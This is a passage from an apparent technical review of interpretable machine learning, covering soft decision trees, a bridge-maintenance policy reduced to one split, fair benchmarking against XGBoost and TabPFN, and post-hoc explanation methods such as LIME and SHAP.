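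Each row appears to come from a single training run. With 2,000 test points, an accuracy near 90 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the annealed soft tree's 1.5-point lead over the one trained at a fixed temperature of 1 could be due to chance. The hardened tree's gain of 8.7 points is far too large to be due to chance.

Raising the steepness during training predates the bridge study. Hehn and Hamprecht (2017), in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees*, started with a steepness of 1 and added 0.1 after each pass through the data. They tried at most 65 passes, which would raise it to 7.5, whereas Moayyedi and Yang went to 100.

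Results on real data also support annealing. In *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, Mao and Cao (2024) raised the steepness in stages on 16 regression data sets and scored every tree with hard splits. At depth 2, the annealed trees explained 70.9 per cent of the variation in the training data, against 55.2 per cent with the steepness fixed at 1 and 68.5 per cent with it fixed at 100. At depth 12, the figures were 95.2, 93.4 and 94.1 per cent, so annealing mattered less in the deeper trees.

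Mao and Cao also recalculated each leaf's value from the training examples that the hard splits sent there. This correction takes little computation for regression trees. In the earlier staircase example, it would cut the hardened tree's error from about 81 to 0.25.

The main evidence against annealing comes from Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*. Their annealed soft tree had a larger error than CART on all eight regression data sets, and more than twice CART's error on one of them (12.20 against 5.78).

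But another experiment by Karthikeyan and colleagues suggests that annealing was not the main cause. Their method replaces the product of gate outputs along a path with a sum, because long products have badly uneven gradients, and it adds extra linear layers during training. When they used annealing in that method instead of straight-through gradients, the error on an aircraft-control data set rose only from 1.72 to 1.73. Going back to the product raised it to 2.02. On two other data sets, annealing made the results worse, but by less than the product did.

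### Pruning the hardened tree

Hardening leaves every gate in place, so Moayyedi and Yang apply three pruning routines in a fixed order.

The first routine removes trivial gates, whose weights the L1 penalty has pushed close to zero. A gate that computes 0.0002·s1 − 0.0001·s2 + 0.5, where s1 and s2 are shares between 0 and 1, always gives a positive result and sends every bridge to the right, so the program deletes the gate and its left branch. The routine compares the weights with the bias because only their ratio matters in a hard tree. For example, a gate that computes 0.0005·s1 − 0.0001 has a tiny weight but still splits the bridges at s1 = 0.2.

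The second routine removes paths that no input can follow. In a tree with single-feature splits, comparing the thresholds is enough to find them. Oblique splits can contradict one another in less obvious ways. Suppose a path requires all of the following:

- s1 + s2 ≤ 0.5
- s1 − s2 > 0.2
- s2 > 0.2

Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot, because the first two force s2 below 0.15. The program collects the conditions on the path to a branch and uses linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear constraints, to check whether any input satisfies them all. If none does, it deletes the branch.

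As described, the solver receives only the conditions from the gates, without the constraints that the four shares of a bridge element lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A path that requires s1 > 0.8 and s2 > 0.3 would therefore stay in the tree, although no bridge element could meet both conditions. Adding these constraints would be easy and might shrink the tree further.

The third routine merges two sibling leaves with the same label and deletes the gate above them. It runs last because the earlier deletions can turn leaves with the same label into siblings. Of the three routines, only removing trivial gates can change a prediction, because it treats small weights as zero, so the pruned tree should be tested separately.

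The printed pseudocode for these routines appears to contain two misprints. The test for trivial gates omits the absolute values, so a weight of −5 would count as small. The test for impossible paths should reverse only the newest condition when it moves to a right branch, but it reverses every condition on the path, so it could delete branches that real inputs reach.

On the artificial data, a stronger L1 penalty led to more pruning, but the strongest penalty lowered accuracy. The cut-off for treating a weight as zero mattered little as long as it stayed below 0.1. Even with a cut-off so low that no gate counted as trivial, the search for impossible paths removed many gates.

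### From 1,023 gates to one split

Moayyedi and Yang simulated steel girders over 200 years. If the agency does nothing, about 6 per cent of the girders in the best state deteriorate to the second-best each year. Maintenance costs 10 units per element, repair 100, rehabilitation 1,000 and replacement 2,000. Failure is more likely in worse states, and the study's assumptions imply an expected annual failure cost of about 1 unit if all the girders are in the best state, 23 in the second, 135 in the third and 621 in the worst.

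The policy's aim was to minimise the total of these costs, discounted at 3 per cent a year. The soft tree had 1,023 gates and 9,216 parameters, about twice as many parameters as the neural network trained for comparison. After hardening and pruning, a single gate remained:

repair if 5.72·s1 − 0.663·s2 − 3.88 ≤ 0, otherwise maintain

Here s1 and s2 are the shares in the best and second-best states. Moayyedi and Yang tested each policy on 1,000 simulated histories. Dividing the standard deviation by √1,000, or about 31.6, gives the standard error of the average.

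| Policy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,540.66 | 640.41 | 20.3 |
| Soft tree | 1,577.03 | 696.20 | 22.0 |
| Hardened and pruned rule | 1,594.28 | 729.60 | 23.1 |

The rule costs 54 units more than the network, or 3.5 per cent. If the two tests used independent histories, the standard error of that difference is about 31, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 units cheaper to 114 units more expensive. The data are therefore compatible with both no loss and a loss of about 7 per cent. Testing both policies on the same starting conditions and comparing them case by case would narrow the range. The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs, and the study reports only one run for each setting.

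Hardening and pruning account for 17 of the 54 units, well within the noise. Marton and colleagues, by contrast, found a heavy loss on CartPole. Annealing is one likely reason for the difference. The bridge task is also more forgiving, because a bridge that gets maintenance for a year too long can still be repaired the next year, while a fallen pole ends the episode.

The strength of the penalty mattered much more. Reducing it to a tenth left the soft tree's cost almost unchanged, at 1,582, but making it ten times stronger raised the cost to 3,754, with a standard deviation of 433. The study does not describe the resulting policy. Under its assumptions, however, repairing every bridge every year regardless of condition would cost about 3,760 on average, with a standard deviation of about 439, if the first year is not discounted. Because these figures are so close, the stronger penalty probably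 erased every useful split and left a tree that always gives the same answer.

### Reading the rule

With only one split, anyone can check the rule by hand. For a bridge with s1 = 0.8 and s2 = 0.2, the score is 4.576 − 0.133 − 3.88 = 0.56, so the rule recommends maintenance. With s1 = 0.6 and s2 = 0.3, the score is 3.432 − 0.199 − 3.88 = −0.65, and it recommends repair.

The second result conflicts with part of the study's explanation. Moayyedi and Yang suggest that maintenance alone may be enough when the best state is more common than the second-best. Here it is twice as common, and the rule still calls for repair. They are right that the rule recommends repair when both states have low shares, or when the second-best state is much more common than the best. But an engineer who relied on their verbal summary would sometimes choose the wrong action, even though the model is transparent.

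More accurately, the rule recommends repair when less than about 70 per cent of the element is in the best state. The cut-off for s1 is 0.678 if s2 is zero and 0.712 if s2 makes up all the rest. The second feature therefore affects the decision only when s1 is between these values, and the simpler test "s1 below 0.7" would give the same answer for every bridge outside that range. Moayyedi and Yang did not test this simpler rule. A direct search for the best threshold on s1 might have found an equally good policy without a soft tree, so the example shows that the procedure can find a simple rule, but not that the procedure was necessary.

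Inside the band, the rule can give a bridge in worse condition less work. A bridge with 69 per cent in the best state and 31 per cent in the second-best gets a repair. If the 31 per cent is in the third state instead, the bridge gets only maintenance, although its expected annual failure cost is about 43 units rather than 8. This happens because the weight on s2 is negative, so a larger second-best share lowers the score, while the third and worst shares have no weight. An engineer could quickly spot the fault from the formula and drop the s2 term.

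### Adding an agency's requirement

The rule has a more serious weakness when a bridge is mostly sound but partly in very bad condition. With 85 per cent in the best state and 15 per cent in the worst, the score is 0.98 and the rule recommends maintenance. In the simulation, maintenance never moves anything out of the worst state, and the expected failure cost is about 94 units a year.

Moayyedi and Yang show how an agency could add its own rule, such as mandatory rehabilitation when more than 10 per cent of an element is in the worst state. They placed this test above the learned split without retraining anything. On 1,000 new histories, the average cost fell from 1,591 to 1,561. This drop is slightly less than one standard error of the difference, so it may be due to chance, but the added test covers a case that the learned rule handles badly.

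An agency could put the same test in front of a neural network just as easily, but with the readable rule it can see how the test and the learned split interact. The split never recommends rehabilitation, so the test is not redundant, and the test overrides the split only where the worst share exceeds 10 per cent. To learn the same about a network, the agency would have to check its output for many conditions.

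Both versions also beat two conventional methods on the same kind of test. The cost was 2,133 for a policy based only on the most common condition state, and 1,759 for one with optimised thresholds on the bridge's estimated reliability. The gap between both versions and the second policy is more than four standard errors.

All these costs depend on the simulated bridges. Moayyedi and Yang assumed the prices and the effects of each action, and they adapted the deterioration rates from a 1998 bridge management system. They also started many bridges in poor condition so that the policy would learn to handle them. On average, 11 per cent of an element began in the worst state, compared with almost none on the 222 Oregon bridges that supplied the data. One row of the printed probabilities for maintenance sums to 1.135 instead of 1, so rebuilding the simulation requires the published code. Moayyedi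 and Yang warn against using the rule on real bridges until the owners have checked the assumptions.

The study compares the rule's cost with the network's but does not try to explain the network. David Yang (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Bridge Management Considering Asset and Network Risks*, had trained a policy of that kind and examined its decisions afterwards to make them transparent. Examining the network that cost 1,541 in the same way might have revealed a similar cut-off near 70 per cent, or a more complicated pattern that explains its slightly lower cost.

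## Comparing the tree's accuracy with that of black-box models

Moayyedi and Yang tested the pruned bridge rule separately from the soft tree it came from, so the average cost they report is for the rule an engineer would read. Other comparisons with black-box models are often less careful. Researchers may test a large soft tree that blends all its leaves, then explain a smaller tree, a single path or a few selected weights.

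### What a fair test requires

TabArena, a public benchmark for tabular data, compares methods on equal terms. Its maintainers selected 51 data sets from 1,053 candidates (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). They also fixed the split between training and test data in advance, so every method is trained and tested on the same cases (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, TabArena also uses nested cross-validation, in which an inner round of tests chooses each method's settings and an outer round measures the result on data not used in that choice.

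Small data sets give unstable results, so they need repeated tests on more train-test splits. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports TabArena results on nine splits for each of the 15 larger data sets and an average of about 19 for the 36 smaller ones. Repeated tests also let a researcher compare two models split by split. If a black box scores 85, 80 and 83 per cent on three splits and a tree scores 84, 79 and 82, both models' scores vary by five points, but the tree is one point behind on every split.

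A soft tree starts from random weights, so its accuracy should be measured over several training runs. When Bertsimas and colleagues trained five small trees with the same settings on the CIFAR-10 photographs, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A one-point lead could therefore come from a single lucky run.

Tuning matters even more. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its rating is 1,329 with tuned settings and 1,203 with default settings, so the tuned version should win about two out of three comparisons with the untuned one. If a researcher tunes a soft tree but leaves XGBoost at its defaults, any advantage the soft tree shows may come only from the tuning.

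Accuracy figures can make a large difference in errors look small. On the MNIST digits, the best soft tree that Bertsimas and colleagues trained had an accuracy of 98.87 per cent, compared with 99.87 per cent for the best network they cite. The soft tree made almost nine times as many mistakes, although the accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

The last requirement, which applies only to models that people will read, is to measure the accuracy of the exact model that the explanation describes. Which model that is depends on what the reader sees.

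| What the reader sees | What the researcher should score |
|---|---|
| The path to the most probable leaf | The prediction of that leaf alone |
| A diagram of the hardened tree | The hardened tree, after any pruning |
| A diagram with the three largest weights at each gate | The tree with every other weight replaced by its average contribution |
| Every gate and leaf of the soft tree, with all their weights | The averaged prediction |

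Researchers most often report the averaged prediction, which goes with the explanation that almost nobody could read in full.

### Soft trees against forests, boosted trees and networks

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their soft trees with CART, XGBoost and random forests, which average many trees trained on random samples of the data. They built two kinds of soft tree, one with weighted-sum splits and one with convolutional splits, which slide a small learned filter across an image and then add up the results. The table gives the best model of each type. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except those for the MIMIC-IV intensive-care data, which are AUCs.

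| Data set | Soft tree, weighted sums | Soft tree, convolutional | CART | Random forest | XGBoost | Best network cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 74.00 | not tested | 67.43 | 74.70 | 75.06 | none |
| MNIST (digits) | 98.61 | 98.87 | 86.00 | 94.18 | 97.74 | 99.87 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 90.55 | 92.21 | 79.97 | 84.42 | 90.81 | 96.91 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 53.29 | 68.64 | 30.46 | 43.03 | 55.41 | 99.5 |
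| Celeb-A (faces) | 95.67 | 97.00 | 85.18 | 92.45 | 96.45 | none |

On MIMIC-IV, the soft tree is about one point behind XGBoost and 6.6 points ahead of CART. It closes 86 per cent of the gap between CART and XGBoost, which is a good result for a single tree.

The image results depend on the type of split. Bertsimas and colleagues say that their approach outperforms the other tree methods on almost all the data sets, and the convolutional trees do so on all four image sets. But the trees with weighted-sum splits, which are easier to read, beat XGBoost only on MNIST. The difference on Fashion MNIST could be due to chance, since an accuracy near 90 per cent on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points. XGBoost leads by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points on Celeb-A.

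Bertsimas and colleagues also seem to have put more effort into the soft trees than into the rival models. For MNIST, they trained five trees at each of seven depths and then grew each one further, which gave them about 70 trees of each kind to choose from. They trained one model of each rival type, choosing its settings by cross-validation. Random forests with default settings usually reach about 97 per cent on MNIST, so the table's 94.18 per cent for random forests is a weak baseline.

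The soft trees do much worse than neural networks on difficult images. The best convolutional tree misclassifies 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the best network that Bertsimas and colleagues cite, which was pretrained on other images, misclassifies 0.5 per cent. They attribute much of the difficulty to the number of classes, because trees trained to separate one class from the rest reached average AUCs between 84.75 per cent (cats) and 95.92 per cent (ships). However, these AUCs are not comparable with the ten-class results. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent on any two-class task but an accuracy of only 10 per cent on a balanced ten-class task, so accuracy on the ten-class task would be lower even if the trees had learned equally well.

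### How much of the accuracy comes from the leaves

Each leaf of Bertsimas and colleagues' trees holds a linear model instead of a fixed distribution, so a leaf for MNIST computes ten weighted sums of 784 pixels and has 7,850 parameters, including the biases. A full tree of depth 8 has about 2.2 million parameters, eleven times as many as Frosst and Hinton's tree of the same depth, and over 90 per cent of them are in the leaves.

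Linear leaves affect how easily people can read the tree, as well as its accuracy. Even if one leaf had nearly all the path probability, the route to it would end in a formula instead of an answer. For an intensive-care patient, that formula weighs 14 risk factors, much as a logistic regression does. Logistic regression passes one weighted sum of the features through a sigmoid function, so it is equivalent to a single gate. A tree with no gates and one linear leaf would also be a logistic regression. Bertsimas and colleagues do not include logistic regression in their MIMIC-IV comparison, so one cannot tell from their results how much the gates add.

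All the reported scores are for the averaged prediction, and the trees explained are not the ones that scored best. The MIMIC-IV diagrams show gates from full trees of depth 4, which averaged an AUC of 70.76 per cent with the sample penalty, 4.3 points below XGBoost and only 3.3 above CART. The highest average, 73.96 per cent, came from trees of depth 10 with 32 extra leaves. Such a tree has 1,055 gates and 1,056 leaves, and each gate and leaf has a weight for each of the 14 risk factors.

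The mismatch is greater on the face images. The tree that scored 97.00 per cent used smaller versions of the images, but for the explanation Bertsimas and colleagues trained a new convolutional tree of depth 5 on the full-size ones. They inspected the new tree's 31 gates and displayed six whose weights formed meaningful shapes, such as the area around the eyes or the mouth. The six show that some gates learned recognisable features, but the other 25 also affect every averaged prediction, so a reader who saw only the six would get too favourable an impression of the tree.

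### Soft trees and logistic regression on clinical data

A smaller study includes logistic regression, which Bertsimas and colleagues left out. In *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) implemented Frosst and Hinton's design and tested it on seven clinical data sets. Shamir trained on 80 per cent of each data set, tested on the other 20 per cent, and averaged the AUC over five random splits.

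| Data set | Hard tree | Logistic regression | Soft tree | Random forest (1,000 trees) | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Heart failure | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Liver disease | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Stroke | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
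| Thyroid disease | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Shamir concludes that the soft tree achieves state-of-the-art results because its AUC is comparable to that of XGBoost, random forests and logistic regression. Its average AUC does match XGBoost's, but Shamir limited every tree-based method to a depth of three and reports no tuning. The depth limit probably lowered the accuracy of both XGBoost and the random forest, since a random forest normally uses much deeper trees and XGBoost's best depth varies from one data set to another.

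Logistic regression equalled or beat the soft tree on every data set except thyroid disease. A soft tree of depth 3 has seven gates, each with its own weighted sum, while a logistic regression has only one weighted sum. On six of the seven tasks, logistic regression would therefore have given readers less to follow with no loss of accuracy. The differences of 0.01 are too small to show that logistic regression is better, but they give no reason to prefer the tree.

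Shamir also ran simulations with 1,000 to a million cases and 50 to 500 features, of which 30 affected the outcome. In most of these, the soft tree and XGBoost had similar AUCs, higher than those of logistic regression, the random forest and the hard tree. Soft trees can therefore be worth their extra complexity when the outcome depends on combinations of features that one weighted sum cannot express. Outcomes in the clinical data sets, apart from thyroid disease, do not seem to depend on such combinations.

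Shamir's diagram of the heart failure tree shows only the features with the largest weights at each gate. As with the MIMIC-IV diagrams, the published score is for the full tree, which contains more than the diagram shows. Training took 30 to 60 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with at most a few seconds for the other methods, though this would rarely matter for data sets of this size.

### How strong the baselines are in 2026

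XGBoost and similar programs led on tabular data for years. Marton's dissertation, published in 2026, still describes them as the state of the art, but by then a different kind of model had overtaken them on the standard benchmarks.

The best-known example is TabPFN, a neural network with the same basic architecture as a language model. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that the model's developers train it in advance on many artificial data sets. A lender would give it the records of past applicants and a new application, and it would predict the outcome without changing its weights. Version 3.5, which Prior Labs released in September 2026, has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million rows.

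The table below shows some of the TabArena ratings from that month. The last column gives the share of comparisons that each model should win against tuned XGBoost, calculated from its rating.

| Model | Elo rating | Expected wins against tuned XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 96% |
| TabPFN-3 (released in May 2026) | 1,631 | 85% |
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and combined | 1,474 | 70% |
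| CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, tuned | 1,382 | 58% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,329 | – |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,203 | 33% |

Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of about 85 to 88 per cent for models of this kind and 83 to 86 per cent for boosted trees, so the typical gain was a few percentage points at most. The newest version may have widened the gap. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, each extra percentage point of accuracy would mean 1,000 more correct predictions.

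The lead also depends on the data. Prior Labs reports that tuned and combined neural networks still do best on large data sets and when the test cases come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital that was not in the training data. Lenders use past data to predict future outcomes, so a test with random splits may overstate how accurate any of these models would be for them. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC, and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU). XGBoost may therefore have been a suitable model to compare with Bertsimas and colleagues' tree on MIMIC-IV, although newer models lead on most other tabular data sets.

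Neither soft-tree study included a baseline like TabPFN. Bertsimas and colleagues published theirs in 2024, when XGBoost was a reasonable baseline. Shamir's appeared in December 2025. By then, TabPFN had outperformed boosted trees on many tasks, so comparison with a shallow XGBoost without reported tuning was no longer enough to support a claim of state-of-the-art accuracy.

Soft trees also compete with other models that people can read. TabArena includes the explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model, but no soft tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, by Billa and colleagues, includes neither soft trees nor black-box models. The study allowed each method up to 50 rounds of tuning per split and limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six to keep them readable. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula,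 performed best on regression tasks. On two-class tasks, the explainable boosting machine performed slightly better than the rest, and most of the other methods had similar ranges of scores.

Anyone who proposes a soft tree for loan data should test it against an explainable boosting machine and a logistic regression as well as TabPFN. A tree that is two points less accurate than TabPFN may still be a sensible choice, but not if an equally readable model is only one point less accurate.

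### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Some older evidence supports Rudin's view that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) offer an explanation in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*.

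Semenova and colleagues base their argument on the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best. If this set takes up a large share of all possible models, and simple models are well spread among them, the set is likely to contain at least one simple model. Researchers can rarely measure the set directly, so Semenova and colleagues suggest checking whether several very different methods reach similar accuracy. If they do, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

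Noise in the outcomes makes this more likely. Suppose that even the best possible rule for a loan file is right about only 70 per cent of applicants, because repayment also depends on illness, divorce and other events that the file cannot contain. A simpler rule makes the opposite prediction for 5 per cent of applicants. For those applicants, it is right 30 per cent of the time instead of 70, so its overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 0.4, or two percentage points. If the best rule were always right, the same disagreement would lower accuracy by five points. A lender who accepts a loss of two points can therefore choose from a much wider range of rules when the outcomes are noisy.

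In practice, the loss of accuracy may be smaller still, because simple and complex models tend to disagree about borderline applicants, for whom neither model's prediction is much better than a guess. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) also finds that noisy data lead analysts to choose simpler types of model, and that a larger share of the models within those types perform well.

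Shamir's diabetes results pass the practical check, since a hard tree, a logistic regression, a soft tree, a random forest and XGBoost all had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. The evidence from MIMIC-IV is mixed. The soft tree, the random forest and XGBoost are within 1.1 points of one another, but CART, the ordinary tree and the easiest model to read, is more than six points behind the lowest of them.

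The argument has little support for images. People can label a clear photograph almost without error, so there is very little noise to make different models equally good. A pixel also means nothing by itself, so short rules about pixels are unlikely to work. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranges from 30 per cent for CART to 99.5 per cent for the best network, and a small tree on raw pixels is very unlikely to close that gap. The same applies to language, where a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Rudin herself accepts that some high-stakes applications might need a complete black box.

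Even for tabular data, the argument shows only that a simple model probably exists. That model may be difficult to find, and it may not be a soft tree. The argument also doesn't establish how much accuracy a lender or a hospital should be willing to give up. TabPFN's consistent wins on TabArena suggest that many of the remaining differences in accuracy are real, even when they are small.

### What to do when the gap is too large

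If the most accurate readable tree is still not good enough, one option is to make each split more powerful. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let a gate divide a single feature into several ranges. For example, one gate can send applicants who are under 25 or over 70 to the left and everyone else to the right, which would take an ordinary tree two splits. To train a gate, their program does the following:

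1. For each feature, it fits a small inner tree that divides the feature's values into ranges.
2. It assigns the ranges to branches so that the outcomes within each branch are as similar as possible.
3. It keeps the feature that gives the best result.

The tests covered 26 classification data sets with three splits each. Every method had 50 rounds of tuning at each depth, which meets the requirement of equal effort. The best trees averaged 86.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.2 per cent for CART. With up to three branches per gate, the average rose to 87.8 per cent. A three-way tree of depth 3 (84.6 per cent) did slightly better than a CART tree of depth 5 (84.0 per cent), so an applicant's explanation could be two gates shorter.

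These are hard trees, and the published accuracy is that of the tree in the diagram. Readers can see every part of them, although a gate with five ranges takes longer to understand than one threshold. But the main comparison includes only other trees, so it does not show how much of the accuracy gap to XGBoost or TabPFN the new splits would close.

For images, better splits on raw pixels will not be enough. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán instead use a neural network to turn the image into learned features and a sparse oblique tree to make the final decision from them. The tree can be short and sharp, but it is only as readable as its features. A reader who learns that feature 212 exceeded a threshold still has to find out what makes that feature large, which depends on all the layers of the network that compute it.

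Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, kept the network and penalised it for being hard to imitate with a small tree. During training, they repeatedly fitted a hard tree to the network's predictions and measured the average number of splits an input passed through. This path length changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate it from the first network's weights, and used the gradient of the estimate. On medical records of patients with sepsis and HIV, the penalised networks were easier to imitate with small trees and remained accurate.

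The tree in this method is a post-hoc explanation, because the network still makes the predictions. The penalty reduces the difference between the tree and the network, but it doesn't make the network's computation easier to follow.

A third possibility is to let the tree classify the cases it handles well and pass the others to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) adds a small penalty, λ, for every case that the tree passes on. Suppose that 100 past applicants reach a leaf, where the tree misclassifies 30 of them and the black box misclassifies 20. With λ = 0.05, the total for passing them on is 20 + 5 = 25, which is less than 30, so the leaf passes them to the black box. With λ = 0.15, the total is 35, so the tree classifies them itself. Raising λ therefore gives more applicants a readable explanation but lowers accuracy somewhat.

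On 15 data sets, an ordinary CART tree converted in this way averaged 85.35 per cent accuracy when it had to decide at least a quarter of the cases itself, and 83.93 per cent when it had to decide at least three quarters. Two other, more elaborate algorithms, which take the black box into account while building the tree, did about as well, and the average scores of all the methods were within 0.60 points of one another. A standard CART program is therefore enough for most data sets, and there is no evidence that a soft tree would do better in this role.

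Schwartz and colleagues also tried the method on photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first detects 112 concepts that people can understand, such as the shape of the bill, and a tree of depth 8 uses them to identify the species. With the option to defer, the combined system matched the accuracy of an existing model that uses a neural network with about 60,000 parameters for the second stage. The tree classified 57 per cent of the photographs itself, and for these the path through the tree gives its complete reasoning from the detected concepts to the species.

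The other 43 per cent get no such explanation, because a network decides them directly from the pixels. The concept detector is opaque for every photograph, even when the tree makes the decision. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a hooked bill, the explanation will be faithful to the tree's decision but cite a bill that the bird does not have. Researchers should therefore report both the accuracy of the whole system and the share of cases that the tree decides.

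Language models are much too large for any of these trees, but researchers have also tried to train them to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small language model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part unnecessary for a chosen task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right quotation mark. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance, and people could follow some of them step by step. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the method had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability. Like an L1 penalty on a soft tree's gates, the method simplifies the model that makes the predictions, but the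 paper explains how the model performs only selected tasks, not the model as a whole.

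## Explaining a black-box model after training

Lenders who use a black-box model for its accuracy still have to explain refusals. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to tell applicants the main factors behind a refusal (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023, *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*). Most post-hoc methods find such factors by running the trained model on many altered inputs and summarising its outputs. These methods work with almost any model, but the summary leaves out most of what the model does.

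### Fitting a simple model around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one input. For a loan application, it works as follows:

1. Create several thousand artificial applicants by randomly changing the real applicant's values. For a text, remove words instead, and for an image, grey out patches.
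2. Run the black box on each artificial applicant and record the default probability.
3. Give each artificial applicant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real applicant and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, an artificial applicant at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at a distance of 2 has a weight of 0.02.
4. Choose a small number of features and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded probabilities, so that errors on close neighbours count most.
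5. Show the applicant the features and their weights in this sum.

The width of the neighbourhood can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the black box predicts the lowest default probability for loans of £10,000 and adds 0.02 for every £1,000 above or below that. An applicant asks for £12,000. If the weighted samples follow a bell curve centred on this amount, with a standard deviation of £1,000, the line LIME fits rises by about 0.019 for each extra £1,000. With a standard deviation of £5,000, the slope drops to 0.006 because many samples lie below £10,000, where risk falls as the loan grows. Both figures come from the best straight-line fit for their own neighbourhood, and the method does not determine which neighbourhood matters to the applicant.

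Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum may fit badly if the black box curves sharply even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the artificial samples and showing the result to the user.

"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME on models whose important features were known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. On average, LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the features a simple model uses. But the test did not check whether LIME gave those words the right weights, and a black box with hundreds of interacting features is a harder case.

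### Dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that baseline and the applicant's prediction among the features. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among players who earned it together. The share of feature i is

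φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain i. In the usual version, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the other features take values from background data, such as past applicants. The fractions weight the terms so that φ_i is the average change in output when the program fills in feature i, over all possible orders of filling in the applicant's values one feature at a time.

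Suppose a black box gives a default probability of 0.6 to people with both low income and high debt, and 0.1 to everyone else. An applicant has both. The table shows the calculation using background data from two branches of the bank, assuming that income and debt vary independently within each branch.

| | Northern branch | Southern branch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of customers with a low income | 50% | 20% |
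| Share of customers with a high debt | 20% | 50% |
| Average output (baseline) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average with the applicant's income filled in | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Average with the applicant's debt filled in | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Output with both filled in | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP value of income | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value of debt | 0.30 | 0.15 |

For the northern branch, filling in income first raises the average by 0.05, and filling it in second raises it by 0.25, so its SHAP value is their mean, 0.15. SHAP therefore attributes the high risk mainly to debt in the north and to income in the south, although the applicant and the black box are the same. SHAP explains why this applicant's risk is higher than that of the group in the background data, and the lender has to choose that group.

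In both columns, the SHAP values add up to 0.45, which is the prediction minus the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets a value of zero and that a feature's value never falls when the model changes to rely more on that feature. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three properties.

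This result does not show that a sum describes the model well. The black box in the example checks for a combination, so paying off the debt would cut the applicant's risk by 0.5, not by the 0.30 or 0.15 in the table. A model that added separate penalties for income and debt could produce the same SHAP values. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that post-hoc explanations may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction, as happens here even though every number is exact.

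### Sampled estimates and exact values

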